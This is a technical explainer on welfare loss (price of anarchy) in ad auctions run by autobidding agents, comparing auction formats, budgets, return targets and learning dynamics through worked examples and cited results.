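If A and B were unconstrained utility maximisers, each would bid its true value. A would win impression 1 for nothing and B would win impression 2 for $1, for a total welfare of $200. A would not outbid B for impression 2, because paying $100 for something worth $1 would leave it $99 worse off, however little it had paid for impression 1. In general, when everyone bids their true value, the highest bidder is the one who values the impression most, so a second-price auction loses no welfare.

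Utility maximisers can have bad equilibria too. Suppose a single impression is worth $1 to one bidder and $100 to another. If the first bids $1,000 and the second bids nothing, neither can gain by changing its bid, and 99% of the possible welfare is lost. *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (2012) sets such equilibria aside as artificial, because bidding above its value never helps a utility maximiser and can cost it money.

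Value maximisers need a different treatment, because bidding above value is often their best policy. In the A and B market, A has to bid 101 times its value to win as much as its target allows. Assuming that nobody overbids would eliminate the loss in the theory, but it would also exclude the way advertisers ask their agents to bid.

### Adding budgets and other limits

A budget can make an agent bid less than its value, so fact 1 no longer holds for everyone. The bound still holds if each impression is small compared with every budget. We can show this by sorting the advertisers into two groups at equilibrium.

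An advertiser that wins impressions worth at least its whole budget contributes that full budget to liquid welfare, which is the most it could contribute under any allocation. The remaining advertisers win impressions worth less than their budgets and pay no more than those impressions are worth, so they have money left and their agents have no reason to bid below value. If one of these advertisers loses an impression it would win in the optimal allocation, the actual winner pays at least what the impression was worth to that advertiser. Adding up the two groups again gives 2W ≥ OPT.

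This argument can fail for large impressions. In the earlier example of ten bidders who each value one impression at ten times their budget, an agent may have to bid far below its value even though it has spent nothing.

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta prove the result for any number of limits of the form

total payment ≤ fixed amount + sum of an allowance for each impression won.

For a budget, the fixed amount is the budget and the allowances are zero. For a return target, the fixed amount is zero and each allowance is the impression's value divided by the target. A cap of $2 on the average cost per click gives an allowance of $2 for each click. An advertiser's contribution to liquid welfare is the smallest right-hand side among its limits, since that is the most it could pay.

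With several limits, even a correctly allocated impression needs care. It might count in full towards one limit and for nothing towards another, and the limit that determines an advertiser's contribution may differ between the equilibrium and the best allocation. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta deal with this by looking only at the limits that are binding at equilibrium, and averaging them with the shadow prices as weights. Three things are then true of each advertiser:

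- Its bid for any impression is at least the average allowance for that impression.
- Its contribution at equilibrium equals the average of the right-hand sides, because each binding limit equals what it spends.
- Its contribution in the best allocation is at most the average of the right-hand sides there, because it is at most each of them.

The average allowance can therefore replace value in the short proof. An advertiser with no binding limit wins everything it wants, so it already contributes as much as it can.

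### What the proof needs

Deng and colleagues stress that the proof assumes only that agents stay within their limits and don't bid less than is sensible. The agents don't have to be in equilibrium, so the proof also covers markets in which values change and agents keep adjusting their bids, as long as both conditions hold over the period studied. Agents that are still learning may violate either condition for a while.

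Equilibrium alone does not bound the welfare loss. Suppose one impression is worth $1 to A and $100 to B, and A bids $101 while B bids nothing. A wins for free, and B would have to pay $101 to win, which would violate its target. This is a Nash equilibrium with 1% of the best possible welfare, and other values can make that percentage arbitrarily small. The proof excludes this equilibrium because B's multiplier is below 1. If B bid its true value of $100, A would have to drop out rather than pay $100 for an impression worth $1 to it.

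Moderate underbidding weakens the bound gradually. If every bid is at least a fraction γ of value, the winners of misallocated impressions pay at least γM in total, so M is at most W/γ. Since C is at most W, the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/γ, a formula that Deng and colleagues also give. If agents bid as little as half their value, the bound rises from 2 to 3. Underbidding matters most in auctions that aren't truthful, where bidding low for some impressions can be a good strategy.

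Overspending also weakens the guarantee, but only slightly when bidders miss their return targets by a small amount. If total payments exceed the total value won by 10%, then W + S is at most 2.1W, and the market keeps at least 48% of the best welfare instead of 50%.

Fact 2 requires the winner to pay at least the highest losing bid. If the winner got a discount, this step would fail unless something else about the auction made up for it.

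The bound also depends on accurate value predictions. An agent bids on its prediction of what an impression will bring in, and the proof treats that prediction as the true value. If the predictions are wrong, the agents may keep half of the best *predicted* welfare while the advertisers get less than half of what they could have had. The proof also assumes that each impression has a fixed value and that these values add up, but a second ad shown to the same person may be worth less than the first.

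### Why the typical loss may be much smaller

The short proof discards several amounts that can be large in practice. Putting them back turns the inequality into an exact equation. 2W − OPT is the sum of four amounts, none of them negative:

- the agents' unused slack, W − S
- what agents pay for correctly allocated impressions
- what agents pay for misallocated impressions, beyond what those were worth to their rightful winners
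- what the misallocated impressions are worth to the agents that win them.

In the A and B market, these four amounts are $1, $0, $0 and $1, so 2W is only $2 more than OPT. The loss can be close to half only if all four are close to zero compared with OPT. If agents paid 40% of OPT for correctly allocated impressions, the market would keep at least 70% of the best welfare.

Competition for impression 1 would have this effect. Suppose a third advertiser, C, values impression 1 at $2 and bids that amount. A would have to pay at least $102 for both impressions, which are worth only $101 to it, so it would have to give up impression 2 and the whole loss would disappear.

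A could still take impression 2 if B valued it less, but the possible loss would be smaller. If C valued impression 1 at $50, A could afford impression 2 only if B bid $51 or less for it. The loss would be at most $50 out of $151, or 33%. If C valued impression 1 at $90, the loss would be at most 9%. In this market, a large loss requires A to get a valuable impression for almost nothing.

The agents' multipliers also limit the loss. An impression can be misallocated only if the winner's multiplier is high enough to make up for its lower value. Let r be the highest multiplier divided by the lowest. The winner of a misallocated impression must then value it at least 1/r as much as the rightful winner does. This gives W ≥ OPT − M(1 − 1/r), and the equation above gives 2W ≥ OPT + M/r. Eliminating M leaves

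share of welfare lost ≤ (r − 1) / (2r − 1).

| Highest multiplier ÷ lowest | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 1.2 | 14% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 101 | 49.8% |

These multipliers apply after values are divided by return targets. If all agents used the same multiplier, the bids would rank the advertisers in order of value and no welfare would be lost. Similarly, Deng and colleagues point out that when all advertisers' values come from the same distribution, any equilibrium in which the advertisers behave alike is efficient. Large losses require advertisers to be in very different positions, such as one with many cheap impressions and another that faces strong competition for every impression it wants.

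Deng and colleagues also ran simulations with values derived from a major search engine's auctions. They added an amount to each bid to favour the advertisers that should win, and the strongest version raised welfare by 8.2% under VCG rules. The original auctions must therefore have lost at least 7.6% of the maximum possible welfare. The true loss was probably not much higher, because the gains had almost levelled off as the added amounts grew. That loss would be far below 50%, but the researchers made up the budgets and return targets, so the simulations are weak evidence about the loss in any real market.

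## How the loss depends on the auction format and on what agents maximise

The bound of 2 for second-price auctions doesn't apply to every ad market. The worst equilibrium loses no welfare in some markets but can lose almost all of it in others. The right bound depends on how the auction sets prices, what the agents maximise, whether budgets limit them, and whether each agent chooses its bids separately or multiplies all its values by the same number.

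The table gives the price of anarchy for Nash equilibria with n bidders. Budgets and user costs apply only in rows that mention them. As before, dividing values by return targets makes every target 1.

| Auction | Agents maximise | Bids | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price or VCG | value | one multiplier, at least 1 | 2 |
| Second-price | value or utility (mixed) | at least value | 2 |
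| First-price | value | separate | 2 |
| First-price | value | one multiplier | 1 |
| First-price | value or utility (mixed) | separate | about 2.188 |
| First-price | utility | separate | about 1.16 |
| First-price | utility | one multiplier | about 1.58 |
| First-price with budgets | value | separate | n, or 2 if no impression is worth more than a bidder's budget |
| First-price with budgets | value | one multiplier | n |
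| Generalised second-price (GSP) | value | separate | unbounded |
| Generalised second-price (GSP) | value | one multiplier, at least 1 | 2 |
| Generalised second-price (GSP) | utility | at most value | at most 1.282 |
| VCG with user costs | value | one multiplier | unbounded |

### First-price auctions with separate bids

In the market from the previous section, A values impression 1 at $100 and impression 2 at $1, while B values only impression 2, at $100. Suppose the auctions are first-price and the agents can set each bid separately. A bids one cent for impression 1 and $100.50 for impression 2, and B bids nothing. A wins both and pays $100.51 for $101 of value. To win impression 2, B would have to pay more than $100.50 for something it values at $100. Neither agent can do better, so this is an equilibrium, and welfare is $101 instead of $200, just as in the second-price version.

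The second-price version also had a good equilibrium, in which B kept A away by bidding $200 for impression 2 but paid much less. In a first-price auction B pays what it bids, so it can't win with a bid above $100, and A can afford to beat any bid up to $100. If bids aren't random and B doesn't bid for the impression that is worthless to it, no equilibrium gives impression 2 to B.

The proof for second-price auctions assumed that agents never bid below value. That assumption is unreasonable in first-price auctions, because an agent that pays its own bid often has good reason to bid low. *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding* (Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth, 2022) nevertheless proves that the price of anarchy is exactly 2 when bids are fixed. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to random bids.

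The proof uses the fact that an agent can always meet a return target of 1 by bidding exactly its value for every impression, because it then pays exactly what its winnings are worth. At equilibrium, each agent must therefore win at least as much value as these bids would bring. The next step is to sort the impressions by the bids that the rightful winner faces from its rivals.

- If no rival bids more than the impression is worth to the rightful winner, bidding value would win it. Let C be the total worth of these impressions to their rightful winners. Then welfare W is at least C.
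- If some rival does bid more, the impression sells for more than it is worth to the rightful winner. Let M be the total worth of these impressions. Then total spending S is at least M.

As in the second-price proof, W + S ≥ C + M = OPT and S ≤ W, so 2W ≥ OPT.

The proof uses equilibrium only to rule out that an agent would win more by switching to bidding its values. The bound therefore holds in any market where agents meet their targets and none would win more by making that switch. Aggarwal and colleagues list this condition as a separate solution concept. It is much easier to check than a Nash equilibrium, because a platform with a full log of bids could replay the auctions once per agent, replacing that agent's bids with its values.

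### First-price auctions with one multiplier

If A and B are restricted to uniform bidding, neither can win anything with a multiplier above 1 without missing its target, as shown earlier. Both agents use a multiplier of 1. A bids $100 for impression 1 and $1 for impression 2, B bids $100 for impression 2, and each wins the impression it values most, so welfare is $200. A can no longer get impression 1 for a cent, so it has no slack to spend on impression 2.

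The same happens in every market without budgets. Suppose an impression went to an advertiser other than the one that values it most. The winner bid no more than its own value, so the highest-value advertiser's agent could raise its multiplier to 1, win that impression and keep everything it already had. The market therefore wasn't in equilibrium. The price of anarchy is 1, a result Liaw and colleagues credit to the 2021 paper by Deng, Mao and colleagues that introduced the A and B market.

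This result depends on every agent keeping to one multiplier, and an agent can gain by abandoning it. If A's agent set each bid separately while B's kept its multiplier of 1, A would win $101 of value instead of $100, and B would lose everything. Anyone measuring the loss should therefore check that each agent's bids are a constant multiple of its values before using the lower figure. Even then, the figure doesn't apply if budgets limit the agents.

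### Why a mixture of agents can be worse

Some advertisers maximise utility while competing with autobidders that maximise value. In first-price auctions with separate bids, the price of anarchy is 2 if everyone maximises value and about 1.16 if everyone maximises utility, a figure that Deng and colleagues take from Jin and Lu. With a mixture of the two, the price of anarchy is higher than in either case, at about 2.188, a welfare loss of up to 54%.

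Suppose a bank maximises utility and a games studio maximises value. Only the bank wants impression 1, which is worth $100 to it. Only the studio wants impression 2, which is worth $54.68 to it. This is the paper's worst case with dollar amounts filled in.

The studio wins impression 2 for $0, so it can spend $54.68 on impression 1 without missing its target. It bids $0 for impression 1 in 16% of cases and a random amount up to $84 in the rest. It chooses the amounts so that a bank bid of b dollars wins with probability 16/(100 − b). When the bank wins, its profit is 100 − b dollars, so its expected profit is $16 for any bid from $0 to $84. The bank therefore can't do better than bidding $0, which wins 16% of the time because ties go to the bidder with the higher value.

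The studio's random bids cost it $54.68 on average, which is exactly its slack. Expected welfare is $16 + $54.68 = $70.68, and the best possible welfare is $154.68, so the ratio of best possible to expected welfare is 2.19.

A value-maximising bank would bid $100 and win every time unless the studio paid more than $100. If the bank maximises utility, the studio needs only $54.68 to take the impression 84% of the time, or about 65 cents for each dollar of value the bank loses. The bank then cares about its margin, so a moderate risk of facing a high bid is enough to make it stop competing. The same amount of slack can therefore cause a larger loss when agents maximise utility.

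Deng and colleagues turn this into a general inequality. If a utility maximiser wins an impression worth v with probability x, its rivals must pay at least (1 − x + x ln x)·v for that impression on average. If the rightful winners are value maximisers, the corresponding amount is (1 − x)·v. The difference is x ln x, which is negative. In a market like the one above, the ratio of best to equilibrium welfare is

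1 + (1 − x) / (1 + x ln x),

which peaks at about 2.188 when x is close to 0.16. The paper also proves that no market can do worse.

The example is contrived because the studio gains nothing from impression 1 and would do equally well not bidding on it. The studio's bids also have to follow one exact distribution. The figure is safe to use as a guarantee for a mixed market, but it is little help in estimating the market's likely loss.

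In second-price auctions, the mixture of value and utility maximisers is no worse than value maximisers alone. A utility maximiser bids its true value, so anyone who outbids it pays at least that value, and the proof from the previous section still applies.

### Utility maximisers with one multiplier

In first-price auctions, uniform bidding removes the welfare loss among value maximisers but creates one among utility maximisers. If utility maximisers placed a separate, fixed bid on each impression, there would be no loss at equilibrium. The winner of an impression never bids more than its own value, so a rival that valued the impression more could outbid it and still make a profit. Under uniform bidding, the rival has a single multiplier and must raise all its bids to outbid the winner, which may cost it more on other impressions than it gains on this one.

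Suppose a retailer values each of three impressions at $60. Nobody else wants the first. Two rivals value the second at $31 each, and another two value the third at $41 each. With one multiplier, the retailer therefore bids the same amount for all three.

- If it bids almost nothing, it wins only the first impression and makes $60.
- If it bids $31, it can win two impressions and make $120 − $62 = $58.
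- If it bids $41, it can win all three and make $180 − $123 = $57.

The retailer does best by winning only the first impression, which gives total welfare of $60 + $31 + $41 = $132. Giving the retailer all three impressions would yield $180, so the loss is 27%. The loss is the same in every equilibrium of this market, because the rivals will outbid the retailer whenever it bids less than an impression is worth to them.

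Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues build larger markets of this kind and show that the ratio of best to equilibrium welfare approaches e/(e − 1), about 1.58, a loss of 37%. No equilibrium of these markets is better, so the price of stability is also e/(e − 1). Even a platform that could choose the equilibrium couldn't guarantee more than 63% of the best welfare.

To prove that no equilibrium is worse, they imagine each agent switching to a random multiplier t between 0 and 1 − 1/e, with probability density 1/(1 − t). Take an impression worth v to its rightful winner that now sells for p. After the switch, the rightful winner would win it whenever t is above p/v, and would make (1 − t)·v. The density cancels the factor 1 − t, so the expected profit is

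(1 − 1/e)·v − p,

or more if p is so high that the agent would never win. At equilibrium no switch is profitable, so the agents' total profit must already be at least (1 − 1/e)·OPT minus the seller's revenue. Welfare is profit plus revenue, so it is at least (1 − 1/e)·OPT.

This guarantee covers only markets that have an equilibrium. Some markets with these agents have none, as in the earlier example where the multipliers never settle. The paper also leaves open how large the loss can be when the agents have budgets.

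### Adding budgets

In first-price auctions, budgets raise the price of anarchy for value maximisers from 2 to n if the benchmark can split impressions between bidders. The proof by Liaw and colleagues shows where the extra loss comes from.

An agent that has won less than its budget's worth of value may have lost an impression that it would have won in the best allocation. It could have bid either the impression's value or its shortfall (its budget minus the value it has won), whichever is smaller. That bid would have kept it within its budget and its return target. Since it lost, the impression must have sold for at least that much. The prices of the impressions it should have won therefore cover its shortfall.

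If the benchmark gives each impression to a single bidder, each price has to cover only one bidder's shortfall. The shortfalls then add up to no more than total spending, which is at most W, and the bound is 2. If the benchmark splits an impression among n bidders, one price may have to cover the shortfalls of all n − 1 losers, and the bound becomes n. In the earlier example, ten bidders had $1 budgets and a single impression was worth $10 to each. The impression sold for $1, but that price had to cover a $1 shortfall for each of the nine losers.

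The bound returns to 2 if no impression is worth more to a bidder than its whole budget. Splitting helped in the ten-bidder example because a tenth of the impression was already worth as much as a bidder's whole budget. Under the new condition, splitting can't help, because the shares together are worth no more than the whole impression is to the bidder that values it most, and that bidder's budget is large enough for all of that value to count.

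Uniform bidding does badly with budgets. The price of anarchy is n even if the benchmark can't split impressions, because an agent may have to choose between winning nothing and breaking its budget. With ten bidders and dollar amounts filled in, the example that Liaw and colleagues use looks like this:

- The first bidder has no budget limit. It values one "premium" impression at $101 and nine ordinary ones at $2 each.
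- The other nine bidders have budgets of $100. Each values the premium impression at $10,000 and a different one of the ordinary impressions at $100.

The first bidder uses a multiplier of 1. If one of the others used a multiplier above 0.0101, it would win the premium impression and have to pay more than $101, which is over its budget. With a lower multiplier, it bids at most $1.01 for its ordinary impression and loses both impressions. The first bidder therefore wins every impression, and liquid welfare is $119. Giving each of the others its ordinary impression would have yielded $1,001, more than eight times as much. With separate bids, each of the others could have skipped the premium impression and bought its ordinary one for just over $2.

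The loss can be just as large when no impression is worth more than a budget. Suppose the premium impression is replaced with 100 identical ones, each worth $1.01 to the first bidder and $100 to each of the others. An agent still wins all of them or none, and all of them would cost more than its budget. But the example now depends on 100 impressions having exactly the same price relative to their value. If those prices varied, an agent could raise its multiplier a little and win only a few, and one impression would be enough to bring it to its full liquid value. Losses near this bound therefore seem unlikely where agents buy thousands of small impressions at varied prices, but are more plausible where a few large purchases dominate.

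### Generalised second-price auctions

*Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proves that GSP has no finite price of anarchy for value maximisers that set separate bids. A page with two slots shows how this can happen. The top slot gives an advertiser its full value and the second gives it only 1% of that. Advertiser A's full value is $1 and advertiser B's is $100.

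Suppose A bids $101 and B bids nothing. The price of the top slot is B's bid, so A gets it for free. B gets the second slot for free, which is worth $1 to B. To take the top slot, B would have to pay $101 for something worth $100. Welfare is $2, but it could have been $100.01. Reducing the value of the second slot and A's value further would make the ratio of the best possible welfare to actual welfare arbitrarily large.

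A second-price auction with one slot has a similar equilibrium, but the proof of the bound excludes it because the loser has no good reason to bid below its value. In GSP, an agent that also bids in other auctions can have a good reason to do so. Suppose A bids only $99.50. B could win the top slot for $99.50 and have 50 cents of slack left, or it could bid low and take the second slot for free, which leaves $1 of slack. If B also wants an impression elsewhere that is worth $1,000 and costs $1,000.75, it needs 75 cents of slack, so it can afford that impression only by bidding low here. Assuming that agents avoid senseless bids therefore doesn't rule out underbidding, and the price of anarchy stays unbounded.

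Extreme losses require a second slot that is worth almost nothing compared with the first, which Deng and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. If the second slot in the example were worth half as much as the top one, B would get $50 of value from it and the loss would be 49%. In general, they find that the bound improves when value falls more gradually from slot to slot.

The loss also depends on the pricing rule. In GSP, A can keep B out of the top slot for free, because A's high bid doesn't affect what A pays. If winners paid their own bids, A would have to pay $101 for something worth $1. So the price of anarchy for value maximisers stays at 2 when a first-price auction sells several slots, as Deng, Mao and colleagues note in their 2022 paper.

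The 2026 model of sponsored shopping by Dütting and colleagues has a bound of 2 under GSP. This differs from the unbounded result because the model requires each agent to use one multiplier of at least 1 for all its products. In the two-slot example, B would then bid at least $100, and A couldn't afford the top slot. Dütting and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium always exists in their model, so the bound is never vacuous.

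Anyone applying the bound of 2 to a GSP market should therefore check for bids below value. Return targets alone don't guarantee the bound, and because GSP isn't truthful, an agent may do better by abandoning its single multiplier.

The welfare loss in GSP auctions is much smaller when agents maximise utility. *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* gives an upper bound of 1.282, a loss of at most 22%, when bidders know each other's values and use fixed bids. The upper bound is 2.927 when they are uncertain about each other's values and about the quality scores that the auctioneer gives to ads. Both bounds assume that no bidder bids above its value.

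### When ads impose costs on users

If welfare includes an ad's negative effect on the person who sees it (its user cost), even a truthful auction can lose almost all of the possible welfare. *Autobidding Auctions in the Presence of User Costs* studies a version of VCG that subtracts each ad's user cost from its bid before ranking the bids. A winner without competitors pays the user cost, and the auction shows no ad if every ad's bid is below its user cost.

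One advertiser is enough to produce a large loss. The following numbers come from a construction in the paper.

- Impression 1 is worth $11 to the advertiser and costs the user $10, so showing the ad adds $1 to welfare.
- Impression 2 is worth 10 cents to the advertiser and costs the user 90 cents, so showing the ad subtracts 80 cents.

A utility maximiser would buy only impression 1, which is the best outcome. A value maximiser pays $10 for impression 1 and has $1 of slack, so it also buys impression 2 for 90 cents. In total it pays $10.90 for $11.10 of value, which is within its target. Welfare is then 20 cents, 80% less than in the best outcome. Other values can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

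This is the same cross-subsidy as in the A and B market, except that it harms users instead of a competing advertiser. The return target barely protects them. With one advertiser, total payments equal total user costs, so a target of 1 guarantees only that the ads' value to the advertiser is at least the total user cost. Welfare therefore can't be negative, but it can be close to zero.

The auction could charge more for user costs. In this example, multiplying them by 1.1 raises the price of impression 1 to $11, which uses up the slack and makes impression 2 unaffordable. But advertisers differ in how much slack they have, and the paper proves that a single cost multiplier for the whole market can still lose almost all the welfare. Suitable multipliers restore the bound of 2 if set for each auction, and give a bound of 4 if set for each bidder. In the one-advertiser example, finding the right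 multiplier requires knowing what the impressions are worth to the advertiser, which its bids alone don't reveal.

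## Bounding the loss while agents are still learning

The bounds in the last two sections mostly assume an equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing its bids. Real agents keep adjusting their bids as budgets run down and rivals enter and leave, so they may never reach an equilibrium.

### Why agents may not reach an equilibrium

Finding an equilibrium could be hard even for a computer given every advertiser's values and limits. For agents with budgets in second-price auctions, the problem is *PPAD-hard*. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, which a computer can reach by following a path one step at a time. But the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in every case. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game is among the hardest problems in the class, so a fast method for the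 auction problem would also give a fast method for all of those games.

Learning agents face the same obstacle, because anyone can simulate them. If agents with simple rules always reached an equilibrium quickly, simulating them would give us the fast way to find one that we lack. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* that we should not expect fast learning algorithms to reach an equilibrium in every second-price market.

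Return targets make the problem harder still. Huang, Liu and Yan (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* that finding an exact equilibrium with return targets in second-price auctions is at least as hard as finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game. This holds even when at most two bidders want each impression and no bidder wants more than four. The equilibrium multipliers can also be irrational numbers, which no computer can write out in full.

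These results concern the hardest markets, and a typical market may be much easier. Kroll and colleagues note that first-price auctions with budgets have a unique pacing equilibrium, the market-clearing kind mentioned earlier, and that a computer can find it quickly.

Agents may also fail to settle in markets where an equilibrium is easy to find. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which two algorithms, more sophisticated than the simple cycling rules mentioned earlier, also did not always settle. If a market has several equilibria, as the shoe and hat shops' market did, agents that start at one have no reason to move to another.

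We can still bound the loss if we know something about how the agents learn. One approach assumes only that each agent learns well by a standard measure, while another assumes that all the agents use a particular kind of algorithm.

### Regret

An agent's *regret* is how much more it would have earned from the best fixed strategy in hindsight, if its rivals' bids had stayed the same. Suppose a utility maximiser bids in four first-price auctions for impressions worth $10 each and wins any ties.

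| Round | Rival's bid | Agent's bid | Agent's profit | Profit from always bidding $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $8 | $2 | $6 |
| 2 | $6 | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $3 | $4 | $6 | $6 |
| 4 | $4 | $5 | $5 | $6 |
| Total | | | $13 | $18 |

No other fixed bid would have earned more than $18, so the agent's regret is $5, or $1.25 per round. The agent could have earned even more by matching its rival's bid whenever that bid was below $10, but regret compares the agent only with fixed bids, not with strategies that change from round to round.

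A *no-regret* agent's average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. One simple method is to give each possible bid a weight, raise the weights of the bids that would have done well in the last round, and choose the next bid at random in proportion to the weights. This works whatever the rivals do, as long as the agent has no budget or other limit that links the rounds.

No-regret agents don't have to settle on fixed bids. Suppose two of them compete in second-price auctions for impressions worth $10 to each. In odd rounds the first bids $10 and the second bids nothing, and in even rounds they swap. Each gets every other impression for free and earns an average of $5 per round. A fixed bid of $10 would earn no more, because the agent would have to pay $10 for any impression it won in its rival's rounds. Neither agent has any regret, although their bids change in every round.

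If every agent has no regret, the bids in a round picked at random from a long history follow a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint distribution of bids that no agent could improve on by switching to one fixed strategy. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the reverse is not true, so a bound for coarse correlated equilibria covers more behaviour and may have to be weaker.

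### Smoothness

As shown earlier, utility maximisers without budgets that set separate bids in first-price auctions lose no welfare at equilibrium if their bids are fixed, because anyone who valued an impression more than the winner could slightly outbid the winner. This argument fails for learning agents because their rivals' bids keep changing, so slightly outbidding the winner is not a fixed strategy.

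The proof needs a bid that does reasonably well at any price. Roughgarden and colleagues start with a bid of half the impression's value. If an impression is worth v to its rightful winner and now sells for p, a bid of v/2 either wins and earns v/2, or loses and earns nothing because p is at least v/2. In both cases the profit is at least v/2 − p.

Adding this up over all impressions shows that the agents could together earn at least OPT/2 − S by switching to bids of half their values, where OPT is the best possible welfare and S is total spending. Agents without regret earn at least that much. Their total profit is W − S, where W is actual welfare, so W is at least OPT/2.

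A random bid gives a tighter bound than a half-value bid. Suppose the rightful winner bids t·v, where t is the random multiplier from the earlier proof for uniform bidders, between 0 and 1 − 1/e with probability density 1/(1 − t). As in that proof, its expected profit is at least (1 − 1/e)·v − p. By the same argument as for half-value bids, W − S ≥ (1 − 1/e)·OPT − S, so W ≥ (1 − 1/e)·OPT. The price of anarchy is therefore at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, for any no-regret agents, whether or not they settle. Over a finite number of rounds, the agents' remaining regret must also be subtracted from the lower bound on W.

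An auction is *smooth* if agents have strategies like these, which don't depend on their rivals' bids and guarantee a total profit of at least

a·OPT − b·S

against any bids, for some constants a and b. With b at least 1, the auction then keeps at least a/b of the best welfare when agents have no regret. The first-price auction has a = 1 − 1/e and b = 1.

Smoothness makes it possible to prove a result for a single auction and extend it to millions. Each agent uses the random bid for every impression it should win and bids nothing for the rest, so the inequalities for the separate auctions can be added together. Roughgarden and colleagues show that this extension also works when a second ad shown to the same person is worth less than the first, which the short second-price proof did not allow. The extension fails when impressions are worth more together than separately.

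The guarantee is weaker than at a Nash equilibrium, where the price of anarchy for these agents was about 1.16. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues credit Syrgkanis with showing that the price of anarchy at coarse correlated equilibria can reach e/(e − 1), even in a single auction. The worst possible loss is therefore 37% instead of 14%. They also cite Kolumbus and Nisan, who found that a common family of no-regret algorithms reaches only some of the coarse correlated equilibria in first-price auctions, so agents using those algorithms may never come close to the worst case.

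### Value maximisers and mixed markets

The earlier first-price proof still works for value maximisers. It needs only that no agent would win more value by always bidding exactly its values. Agents without regret meet this condition because always bidding one's values is a fixed strategy, so the price of anarchy is again at most 2. For an impression worth v that sells for p, bidding v brings in at least v − p of value.

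A mixed market needs one more step, because the two inequalities involve different quantities, profit for utility maximisers and value for value maximisers. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues balance them by giving each type of agent a different weight. For utility maximisers, the random bid can be more aggressive. If t runs up to 0.841 with density 0.543/(1 − t), the expected profit is at least 0.457v − 0.543p. The value won by each group then has a lower bound:

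- Utility maximisers win at least 0.457 of what they would win in the best allocation, minus 0.543 of what those impressions now sell for, plus everything they pay.
- Value maximisers win at least 0.457 of what they would win in the best allocation, minus 0.457 of what those impressions now sell for, plus 0.543 of what they pay. The last part comes from their return targets, which ensure that 0.543 of their value is at least 0.543 of their payments.

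When we add the two groups, the payments cover the amounts subtracted, leaving W ≥ 0.457·OPT, a price of anarchy of at most 2.188. This is the same figure as for Nash equilibria in mixed markets, so learning doesn't make the worst case worse there.

The method also covers the hybrid agents described earlier, which give unspent money a weight λ between 0 and 1. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues call this weight the agent's *payment sensitivity* and give bounds that depend on the highest or lowest λ in the market. The table lists values of their formulas at a few points.

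| Payment sensitivities in the market | Price of anarchy at most |
|---|---|
| All 0.79 or less | 2 |
| Between 0 and 0.9 | 2.10 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 2.19 |
| All 0.8 or more | 1.75 |
| All 0.9 or more | 1.66 |
| All 1 | 1.58 |

A few agents that care strongly about payments can therefore weaken the guarantee in a market of value maximisers, even though a market where all agents care strongly about payments has a stronger guarantee.

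### Utility maximisers with budgets

Budgets complicate the argument, because the strategy used in the proof might cost more than an agent can spend. For budgets that limit average spending, Kroll and colleagues solve this by letting the agent use the strategy only some of the time. If an agent has a budget of $50 and the best allocation would give it $200 of value, it uses the strategy a quarter of the time and otherwise bids zero. Its expected payment is then at most $50, and the guarantee shrinks in proportion, from $200 of value to $50 of liquid value.

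Their bounds apply to coarse correlated equilibria among utility maximisers, with n, the number of bidders, as large as one likes.

| Auction | Price of anarchy | Largest loss | Assumes no overbidding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, separate bids | 2.188 | 54% | no |
| First-price, one multiplier | 2.188 | 54% | no |
| Second-price | 2 | 50% | yes |
| Generalised second-price (GSP) | 2.582 | 61% | yes |
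| All-pay | 3 | 67% | no |

All of these bounds are tight. In an all-pay auction, losers pay their bids too. This format is a better model of a contest than of an ad sale.

Budgets raise the first-price bound from 1.58 to 2.188, the same as in a mixed market. An agent whose winnings are worth its whole budget already contributes as much liquid welfare as it would in the best allocation, and it pays no more than it contributes. It therefore has the same role in the proof as a value maximiser did above.

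The result for a single multiplier contrasts with the bound of n for value maximisers with budgets. In the example behind that bound, each agent had to choose between winning nothing and exceeding its budget. If the budget limited only average spending, an agent could avoid this choice by using the higher multiplier most of the time and sitting out the rest.

In GSP auctions, learning weakens the guarantee considerably. Without budgets, Kroll and colleagues find a tight bound of 2.310, compared with at most 1.282 for utility maximisers with fixed bids at a Nash equilibrium.

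For the second-price and GSP auctions, the no-overbidding assumption means that the most an agent could have paid on its winning bids is, on average, no more than its liquid value. Without this assumption, the loss in a second-price auction has no limit. An agent can violate the assumption even if it never bids more than an impression is worth.

### When low regret allows unlimited loss

Suppose two shops compete in 1,000 consecutive second-price auctions for impressions worth $1 to each shop. The small shop has a budget of $10 for all the auctions and the big shop has $1,000. The small shop's agent bids $1 every time and the big shop's agent bids nothing.

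The small shop wins everything for free. Its liquid value is $10, the most it could have paid, while the best allocation has a liquid welfare of $1,000. The loss is 99%, and a smaller budget would bring it closer to 100%. Yet neither agent has any regret, because the small shop couldn't have done better and the big shop would have had to pay $1 for each impression worth $1.

Fikioris and Tardos (2023) present this example in *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions* and credit it to Gaitonde and colleagues. The small shop's winning bids total $1,000, a hundred times its liquid value, so the market fails the no-overbidding test even though no single bid is above value.

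The big shop could have profited by bidding 99 cents every time. The small shop would have won the first ten auctions at that price and had 10 cents left. The big shop would then have won the remaining 990 impressions for at most 10 cents each and made about $890. Regret doesn't include this missed profit because the calculation keeps rivals' bids as they were, even if the rivals would have run out of money.

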